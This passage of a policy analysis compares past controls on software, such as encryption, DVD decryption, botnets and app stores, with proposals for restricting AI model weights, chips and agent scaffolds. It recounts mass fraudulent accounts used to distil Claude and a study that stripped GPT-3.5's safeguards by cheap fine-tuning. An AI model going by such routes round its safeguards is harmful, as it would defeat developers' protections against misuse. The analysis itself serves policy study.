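*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the figures don't show that. The combined share of the five Chinese companies fell slightly, so Z.ai may have gained mainly from its Chinese rivals. The share of companies outside the table grew from almost nothing to about 5%, and some of those companies could also be Chinese. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points from its peak in the week it launched Fable 5, but only 1.5 points from the week before the launch. Because total traffic was growing, Anthropic handled more text at the end of June than at the beginning.

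The daily figures also suggest that Z.ai's traffic rose because of the new model rather than the order. Its older model had been receiving about 63 billion tokens a day. In the first three days after the order, it received between 36 and 50 billion a day, though two of those days were a weekend. Traffic jumped only when GLM-5.2 came out, then settled at about 330 billion tokens a day across both models.

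Chinese models were gaining share long before June. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts their share of OpenRouter at about 2% in mid-2025 and more than 50% a year later. Price probably explains much of this. A million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much.

Developers on OpenRouter can switch models within minutes, so a large reaction to the order should have appeared there first. Governments and big companies take much longer to change suppliers, and their decisions would not show up in these figures. Several European politicians responded to the order by calling for AI under European control, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would still leave it dependent on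 a company that the US government can order to cut off its access.

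## Why some controls held and others failed

The table compares the nine cases on the four measures. In the botnet row, the determined users are the operators and the ordinary users are the customers who rent attacks.

| What was controlled | Control point | Determined users | Ordinary users | Delay | Burden on lawful users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption | American exporters | Not stopped | Many had weak encryption or none | Years, for mass-market products | Heavy: poor security, lost sales |
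| DVD decryption | Websites, makers of players and software | Not stopped | No copying in mainstream products, but pirated films spread | Over two years from secrecy, little from lawsuits | Moderate: no lawful copying tools |
| Pirated works | Indexes, file hosts, internet providers | Not stopped | Use fell when courts blocked many sites | Days to months for games | Moderate: lost files, faults in games |
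| Botnets | Servers and domain names | Most operators returned | Fewer attacks for up to six weeks | Usually weeks to months | Light |
| Hacking tools | Sellers, hosts, secrecy | Not stopped | Cracked copies became less reliable | Over five years for EternalBlue | Light for testers, heavier for researchers |
| Phone apps | Apple and Google | Often stopped on iPhones, not on Android | Most could not install removed apps | As long as the company refuses | Heavy: fees, suppressed political apps |
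| Model weights | Developers, hosts, payment companies | Not stopped | Probably less casual use, but nobody measured it | About a week for LLaMA | Moderate: harmless models deleted |
| Claude Code's scaffold | GitHub | Not stopped | Copies harder to find | Hours | Brief: unrelated projects disabled |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Stopped, but could use other models | All lost access | 18 days | Heavy for so short a time |

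Only Apple's control and the last one did much to stop determined users, while most of the others changed what ordinary users had. Six explanations could account for the differences, but each has at least one case that doesn't fit.

### Does the user have a copy?

Control over software depends on whether people have everything they need to use it, and the file may be only part of that. DeCSS and the June order fit the idea that control ends when users get a copy, but botnets don't. Millions of computers held complete copies of Conficker, yet its author lost control of most of them when defenders blocked its domain names. An iPhone owner can likewise have an app's file and be unable to run it.

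In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft list five things that a network for illegal copying needs: a way to get files into it, connections to carry them, storage, a way to search, and devices that play the files. They noted that lawsuits had mostly targeted search, with some success, but they expected controls on devices to fail. One proposal would have made players look for a watermark, a hidden mark in each file, and refuse unlicensed copies. They argued that people would learn to remove the mark and that buyers would prefer devices without the check.

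The iPhone avoids the technical problem by requiring permitted programs to carry a signature that a pirate can't forge, instead of looking for a mark on forbidden ones. The commercial objection was also weaker than it looked, since people buy iPhones for other reasons and put up with the restriction.

### How many control points are there, and do they cooperate?

Control should be easier when few parties can supply the software and all of them refuse. Danaher and colleagues compare the closures of Megaupload, which stored files, and Kino.to, a popular German site that only linked to films stored elsewhere. Closing Megaupload removed files that were expensive to replace, and film sales rose. After Kino.to closed, new link sites appeared and total piracy did not fall.

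A joint control can also fail when one large participant abandons it. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) argues that the European Union in practice ended the old encryption regime when it abolished controls among its members in 2000. This slightly overstates the EU's role, because the United States had already removed most of its limits that January.

The Claude Code leak is harder to explain this way. GitHub cooperated within hours and disabled far more repositories than it needed to, but a host's cooperation achieves little if people can get the code elsewhere, as they could here. Closing a central meeting place may also leave more places to police. When Hack Forums banned advertisements for booters in 2016, booter customers scattered to separate Discord and Telegram channels, according to Vu and colleagues.

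A system's design also doesn't reliably show how many control points it has. Gnutella, a file-sharing network that followed Napster, had no central index. But most people downloaded without sharing, so a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files, and copyright owners could identify the people who ran those computers. Torrent mirrors of AI models have the same weakness, because only one person may be sharing a copy.

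### Can anyone find the distributor, and what can it lose?

This explains why 321 Studios closed while T-shirts with the DeCSS code stayed on sale, and why Civitai gave in to card companies after ignoring years of criticism. PayPal put similar pressure on booters in 2017 by closing accounts linked to them, and their revenue fell sharply. The operators then moved to cryptocurrency, which was less convenient for customers but beyond PayPal's reach.

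This explanation holds only when the distributor is within reach of a country that forbids the distribution. Norwegian prosecutors knew who Jon Johansen was and tried him twice, but he had broken no Norwegian law. Moonshot is also easy to find and has a lot to lose, yet it published Kimi K3 openly because China allowed it to.

Even then, punishment usually comes after the first copies are out. It can keep a product off the market for years, because a company has to keep selling it, but it does little about a file that somebody needs to post only once.

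### Are there substitutes?

Controls can fail when substitutes are available. By 1999 foreign companies sold hundreds of encryption products, and criminals who lose access to Cobalt Strike can download Sliver. The same objection came up in June 2026, when more than 100 cybersecurity experts told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had said that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. That shows how capable it was, but not whether another model could have done the same.

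Substitutes matter much less to people who never look for them. PGP offered strong encryption for free, but millions of people still used browsers with weak 40-bit encryption. A lawful substitute can even help a control by drawing people away from illegal copies, as Netflix did in Britain. Biddle and colleagues argued that a company competing with illegal copies has to win on convenience and price, and that heavy copy protection makes its product worse than the free version.

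Controls can also fail by prompting others to build substitutes. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing access was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems. Russia and China had military reasons to do so anyway, but Europe did so despite decades of alliance with the United States.

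Substitutes for an AI model appear even when nobody is trying to get around a control. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years, that cuts the requirement by a factor of about 23, and cheaper chips lower the cost further. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore becomes less useful each year, even if they never leak.

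### Do ordinary users care enough to look for a way round?

Most people kept the encryption that came with their browser and used the apps their phone's store offered. Biddle and colleagues saw how much effort matters when they compared songs with films. At the time, file-sharing networks supplied songs quickly and easily, but only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. Copyright law covered both, but films were much larger and most homes had slow connections.

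Ordinary users get round a ban when doing so takes almost no effort. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. That figure includes mere suspicion, and an organisation counts even if only one employee broke the ban. Still, few of these employees were probably experts in evading controls. They wanted help with their work and only had to open a website to get it.

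Whether people try to get around a control therefore depends on how much they want the software compared with the effort of getting it. This fits the evidence from Britain's website blocks, which changed people's habits only when they covered many sites.

### Is the control renewed after each defeat?

The Conficker worm's domain names stayed blocked because defenders blocked new ones every day. The campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike also depended on repeated action. The DVD encryption scheme, CSS, could not be renewed in this way. Biddle and colleagues cite it as an example of a system in which breaking the protection on one device breaks it on every device. The managers of its successor, AACS, could issue new keys, which at least made attackers start again each time.

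Repeated seizures of booters had a more disappointing result. After the seizures of December 2018, the next round came four years later, in December 2022. Another followed in less than five months, but it had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues did find a cumulative effect in online discussions, where customers seemed to feel less safe and some operators said they were leaving the business.

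Repeated website blocks may also become less effective, because the people who are easiest to deter stop pirating first. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, Smith estimates that blocking 53 sites in Britain cut total piracy by 22% among the people affected. He suspects that further blocks would achieve less, because the remaining pirates may be more scattered or less willing to pay. Renewing a control is more promising when it takes away something everybody needs, such as a working key, than when it depends on discouraging people.

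### The arithmetic of secrets

Secrecy is the only control that can work before anyone outside has a copy, and it weakens as more people share the secret. If each of n people independently has a probability p of leaking it, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who hold the secret | Each leaks with probability 0.1% | Each leaks with probability 1% |
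| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The risk of a leak grows with time as well as with the number of people who know the secret. If p is each person's chance of leaking it in one year, ten people who keep it for ten years run the same total risk as a hundred people who keep it for one. To hold that risk to 10%, p must be no more than about 0.1%.

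Nobody knows the right value of p, the chance that any one person leaks in a given year, for model weights. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated p from three other secrets that were exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic science at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year. For a thousand people, the lowest estimate implies a 0.4% chance of a leak each year and the highest implies a 22% chance. Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that made p low, such as counting all 30,000 NSA staff as holders of the PRISM secret.

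The independence assumption leaves out several things that matter for software:

- **Shared causes.** If a hundred employees use a file on one server, a break-in there exposes it however trustworthy they are. Claude Code's source leaked through one packaging mistake, which had nothing to do with how many people knew the code.
- **Influence between people.** Somebody who sees a colleague go to prison may become more careful. In a large group, though, a leaker may feel safer because investigators have more suspects.
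- **Partial access.** Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that organisations divide secrets into compartments and employ professional secret-keepers. An AI company's staff can use a model without being able to copy its weights, so n may be far smaller than the number of employees.
- **Outsiders.** Spies can steal a secret and rivals can rediscover it, even if nobody inside talks.

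The formula is therefore better for comparing arrangements than for predicting leaks. It shows why giving LLaMA's full weights to every approved researcher was much riskier for Meta than keeping them on its own servers would have been. It does not account for how long a secret needs to last. Hagen notes that temporary secrecy is often enough, as it was for the studios when they launched the DVD.

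### Two slogans that the evidence contradicts

Software controls can have an effect even when they don't stop determined users. The encryption controls weakened the encryption in ordinary products, and Denuvo, an anti-piracy tool, protects most of a game's revenue if it goes uncracked for twelve weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the encryption controls failed, and they come close to saying that software anyone can copy almost for free can never be controlled, which is right only about determined users.

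Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) thought, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that limiting the spread of AI code was unlikely to fully prevent misuse on its own, because compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced attackers could steal the code. They expected other measures, such as making computers more secure, to reduce the risk from less capable attackers. Gomes adds that restrictions can push people towards channels that nobody monitors. If so, a control could reduce the number of users but make those who remain harder to monitor.

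Hosting software does not always let a company control who uses it. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but three Chinese AI companies obtained it anyway, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges for training their own models. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, which need not look suspicious on its own. Services that resell access replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, and one ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has reasons to stress the problem, but it also had to admit that its own access rules had failed.

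Customers can sometimes change a hosted model as well as use it. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20.

A company that hosts its software can easily cut off all users but has trouble excluding only the people it means to exclude. If Anthropic had tried to exclude only foreign nationals in June, it would have faced the same false identities and resellers that it faced with the Chinese companies.

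### Which cases people remember

Failed controls are better known than successful ones. Everyone in the field knows about DeCSS, partly because its supporters printed it on T-shirts, but nobody talks about the DVD copier that a large electronics company decided not to build. Hagen sees the same bias in estimates of how often secrets leak. No one can cite a secret that is still perfectly kept, so no one can calculate what share of secrets leak. All three cases Grimes used had been exposed. Including secrets that survived would lower the estimate of p by an unknown amount.

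The selection of cases exaggerates success as well as failure. Police and companies announce takedowns with impressive numbers, but an operator's return months later gets less attention. Some failures also stay hidden. A government that stole a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that a developer's security works.

In the first table, only the rows on pirated works and botnets include studies that estimated what would have happened without the control. The results in the other seven rows rest on timing, partial counts and people's accounts of their own decisions. The best evidence is therefore about people who want free films or cheap attacks on websites. We can learn little from it about a spy agency or a skilled criminal, for whom one working copy may be enough.

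Nine cases are too few to separate six explanations. If each were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations. The explanations also tend to occur together. The June 2026 order succeeded completely, but users had no copy, there was one main control point, and the company behind it was easy to find and had a great deal to lose. We can't tell which of those conditions the order needed.

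## Ways to restrict model weights and agent scaffolds, measured against the record

Most proposals for restricting AI models resemble controls already tried on other software. Those earlier cases are only a rough guide, because weights take up more space than most software, people cannot read them, and few companies can afford to train the best models.

### Securing weights before release

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described five levels of security for model weights in 2024. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 would stop even the best state hackers when stealing the model is one of their top priorities.

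Large model weights are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3 takes about three hours over a gigabit connection. If the developer limited outbound traffic to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need 13 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing the theft.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that securing weights is feasible but needs significant work. They also list two safeguards that would still help after a theft: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can fine-tune to gain dangerous abilities. They judge that neither has even a working prototype.

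The loss of EternalBlue is a discouraging precedent for securing model weights, since the National Security Agency had more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company. But the agency could use its hacking tools only by sending them to other people's computers, where a target could study them, whereas a company can sell access to a hosted model without sending the weights anywhere. Hosted weights are therefore less exposed through use than the agency's tools were, though the precedent still applies to leaks by insiders and accidents. Security measures also don't restrict weights that a developer chooses to publish.

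### Staged access for vetted users

A developer can open a new model to a few vetted users first and admit more as tests go well or defences improve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes such tiers for open-weight models, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. Any testing that might change the decision to publish weights has to be done before they are published.

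Meta and Anthropic both began by limiting access to selected users. Meta gave researchers LLaMA's weights, which leaked on 4chan in about a week. Anthropic gave its partners only hosted access to Mythos 5, so a dishonest partner could have misused the model until Anthropic closed the account, but had no weights to leak.

Vetting becomes less reliable as the number of users grows. A company can check a hundred banks and government agencies by hand, but not millions of customers. Three Chinese companies have already used fraudulent accounts to access Claude. A short list also leaves out legitimate users. Fortra's screening once kept out Microsoft's investigators, and a volunteer who maintains widely used free software would probably have more trouble getting approved than they did.

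### A licence to publish weights

A licence to publish would require a developer whose model exceeded some threshold to submit it for testing and wait for permission before posting the weights. This would go further than anything the United States has tried, since the 2025 rule on weights did not cover published models, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains.

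The tests need not take long. British and American officials published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its hosted launch, though it covered only hacking. Testers would also have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards soon after release.

Encryption licences influenced companies that sold products but had little effect on programmers who shared code freely. Weights are easier to license in one respect, because training a model with trillions of parameters takes a large company that officials can find and fine, whereas any competent programmer could write a version of the Data Encryption Standard from its published description.

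But the company may be in China, where an American licence has no force. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. If the licence were an export control, developers would also have to check who was downloading their models, which another Just Security article says would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse in the United States. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

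### Are weights protected speech?

American free-speech law might also block export controls on publishing weights. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a group of organisations and academics who warned the government that courts might find such controls unconstitutional. They cited cases such as *Bernstein* and *Junger*, in which judges treated source code as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees. He argues that programmers learn ideas from one another's source code, but even an expert cannot read a model's billions of numbers and see what they mean. Weights mainly tell a machine what to do. They also convey information about themselves, but so does everything, so that isn't enough to make them speech. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in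 which a padlock isn't speech even though handing someone a new one may be the best way to explain it.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. People may have a right to use AI models, as they do to play video games, and restricting weights could violate that right if they had no other way to use a model. Most users rely on hosted models, though, so they don't need the weights. Someone might also publish weights to protest regulation, but the government could still win such a case if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

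Others on the legal website Lawfare argue that language models model expressive activity, so they have a clear claim to count as speech and receive the strongest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a limit on transmitting weights targets the dangerous things the weights do. Courts have upheld such limits even on source code, which is far more expressive than weights, as in Eric Corley's DVD case.

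Rozenshtein has the better argument about ordinary downloads, because nearly everyone who downloads Kimi K3 wants to run it. The argument is weaker for researchers, who use software to learn from weights, as Andrew Arditi and colleagues did when they found the pattern behind a model's refusals.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections either way. Judging by the *Bernstein* panel's objections to encryption licences, these might be published criteria, a firm deadline and a right of appeal to a court. A law with all three would be more likely to survive a challenge, even if judges decided that weights are speech.

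### Pressure on hosts and buyers

Once weights are public, a government can still pressure the websites that distribute them, the data centres that run them and the organisations that use them. A September 2026 article in Lawfare mentions proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table".

Pressure on Hugging Face would probably work much as it did on Civitai, where casual visitors could no longer find the deleted models but people who knew where to look could still get some of them. Britain's website blocks are a less promising precedent than they look, because people who pirate films have to come back for each new release and so keep running into the block, while someone who has downloaded a model can use it for years without visiting the site again.

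Data centres are a better control point for the largest models, because few people own enough chips to run them. But a data centre's owner may see only that a customer has rented chips, not which model is running on them. Open-weight models have no equivalent of the licence numbers that let Fortra recognise cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. If hosts had to inspect their customers' work, lawful customers would lose much of the privacy that made them want their own model.

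Rules for buyers, such as the US government's bans on purchasing Chinese models, affect only organisations that obey them. That may be enough if officials are worried about hidden flaws in the models or dependence on China, but it does not stop a criminal from using the models for help with hacking.

### Limits on chips

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Published files are hard to control for the same reasons that controls on encryption code failed. Chips are much easier to control because they can't be downloaded.

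The US rule of November 2026 limits how much computing power foreign data centres can supply to Chinese companies before chip exporters need a licence. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count as one, and those already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

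The table shows what a company could do with 750 H100s, assuming that each averages 40% of 10^15 operations a second during training.

| Task | Result with 750 H100 chips |
| --- | --- |
| Train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 rule | Takes about 10.6 years |
| Train the largest original LLaMA model | Takes about 21 days |
| Run Kimi K3 on 24 chips a copy | 31 copies at once |

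The rule could seriously obstruct the training of new leading models, but it barely limits the use of existing ones. It also does nothing about criminals who rent a few dozen chips. Because training methods keep improving, a company will be able to train a better model within the same limit each year.

Early reports suggest that Chinese developers are falling behind schedule. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source said the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 would not arrive until about mid-2027, KIberblick writes.

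This is weak evidence that the rule works. All of it comes from unnamed insiders, and a company that is running late has an incentive to blame the US government. The rule took effect only on 19 November, and the source who explained GLM-5.5's existing delay attributed it partly to better defences against distillation. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose. The forecast is still plausible, because overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly decisive in developing Kimi K3.

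On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models with two to three trillion parameters.

Smuggling is another weakness. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 before American prosecutors broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, about seven times the new limit. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single point of control and recommends combining several.

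Gomes proposes building the control into the chip, so that the chip could prove what kind of work it was running or block work that nobody had approved. The iPhone shows that such a lock can hold against skilled people trying to break it. But data centres already contain huge numbers of chips without such locks, and Barnett and colleagues say this technology lacks even a working prototype. A lock on chips would also give governments the kind of power Russia used to make Apple remove an opposition party's voting app.

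### Defences against distillation

A company can make it harder for others to copy its hosted model by collecting the model's answers. It can look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, limit how many questions each account can send, hide the model's reasoning, or add decoys to its traffic as Claude Code did.

A cap on each account's use could make a model harder to copy than a DVD. DVDs were hard to protect because anyone who can watch a film can record it in one viewing, while a company that wants to distil a model needs a huge number of answers. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges, the three Chinese companies it accused of distilling its models would have needed about 160,000 fraudulent accounts instead of 24,000. Many honest programmers would hit such a cap within days, so the company would need to raise it for people it trusted, and those accounts would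 then become valuable to resellers.

The defences therefore need constant renewal, like the campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). But the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests the defences are improving too.

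Chip limits and distillation defences strengthen each other, because a company that is short of chips has more to gain from training on the answers of a rival's model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the US government and American companies restricting access to both at once. Combining the measures may be the best way to slow a competitor, but it will be hard to tell which one caused any delay.

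### Accounts and registries instead of scaffold code

Restricting the code of agent scaffolds looks hopeless, since a useful one can be about 100 lines long and even a sweeping takedown left copies of Claude Code's source in circulation. The legal case would also be weaker than for weights, because scaffolds are source code that programmers read and discuss, which gives them a much stronger claim to be speech.

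Rules on model accounts have a better chance of working. A provider could require proof of identity before it lets an agent scan other people's networks, and suspend accounts whose agents behave like intruders. Anthropic was able to ban the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who misused Claude Code, even though they had built their own framework. Tracing them took about ten days, so providers should mainly aim to do this faster. They would also have to share what they learn, or a banned customer could open an account with a competitor.

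Registries of add-ons such as skills can protect users from malicious ones, but they can do little to stop a user who wants a harmful add-on. Most scaffolds will load an add-on from any folder, much as Android phones allow sideloading.

Rules on accounts don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model at home, so the rules can achieve less as such models improve.

### Does restriction make things worse?

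Many critics, including Gomes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, think that restrictions move people to models that nobody supervises and leave defenders without good tools. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, some users will turn to unauthorised tools, some will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others will choose providers outside Western regulation. Many countries have few alternatives of their own. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip that AI needs.

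An equally important argument is that restrictions can also hinder defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Hugging Face needed a Chinese open-weight model to investigate its July break-in. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic and many cybersecurity leaders thought the abilities that prompted the June order were routine for defenders.

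Gomes's evidence only partly supports the argument. Chip smuggling and the use of banned chatbots at work show that people evade controls, but they do not show that restricting weights would leave society less safe overall. The June order gave users a strong reason to switch to open models, but traffic on OpenRouter barely changed in the weeks after. Gomes also accepts that restrictions work better when users have access to a monitored and subsidised cloud service.

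Supporters of restriction can reply that a delay of a few months is worth having if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders get it first. Without a restriction, attackers get an equivalent model four months later, which is roughly the current gap between closed and open models. If a restriction adds six months, they get it after ten. The table shows how many flaws would remain by then in each case, at two invented repair rates.

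| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 10 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 410 | 107 |
| 2% | 922 | 817 |

If repairs are fast, the extra six months remove about three quarters of the flaws that attackers could have used, but only about a tenth if repairs are slow. A flaw counts as fixed only when users have installed the fix, and many had not done so when WannaCry struck.

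The critics are right if people can easily get a comparable model from a provider that watches them less closely, and if the restriction hurts defenders more than attackers. Both are true of most small and medium-sized models today. The delay does more good than harm only if the restricted model is well ahead of anything users can download and defenders have access to it while others wait.

Foreign developers must also be unable or unwilling to publish an equivalent soon, which depends largely on China. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) observes that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them.

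Mythos 5 was probably far enough ahead in June 2026, but the order against it also blocked the approved defenders from using it to find flaws during the delay.
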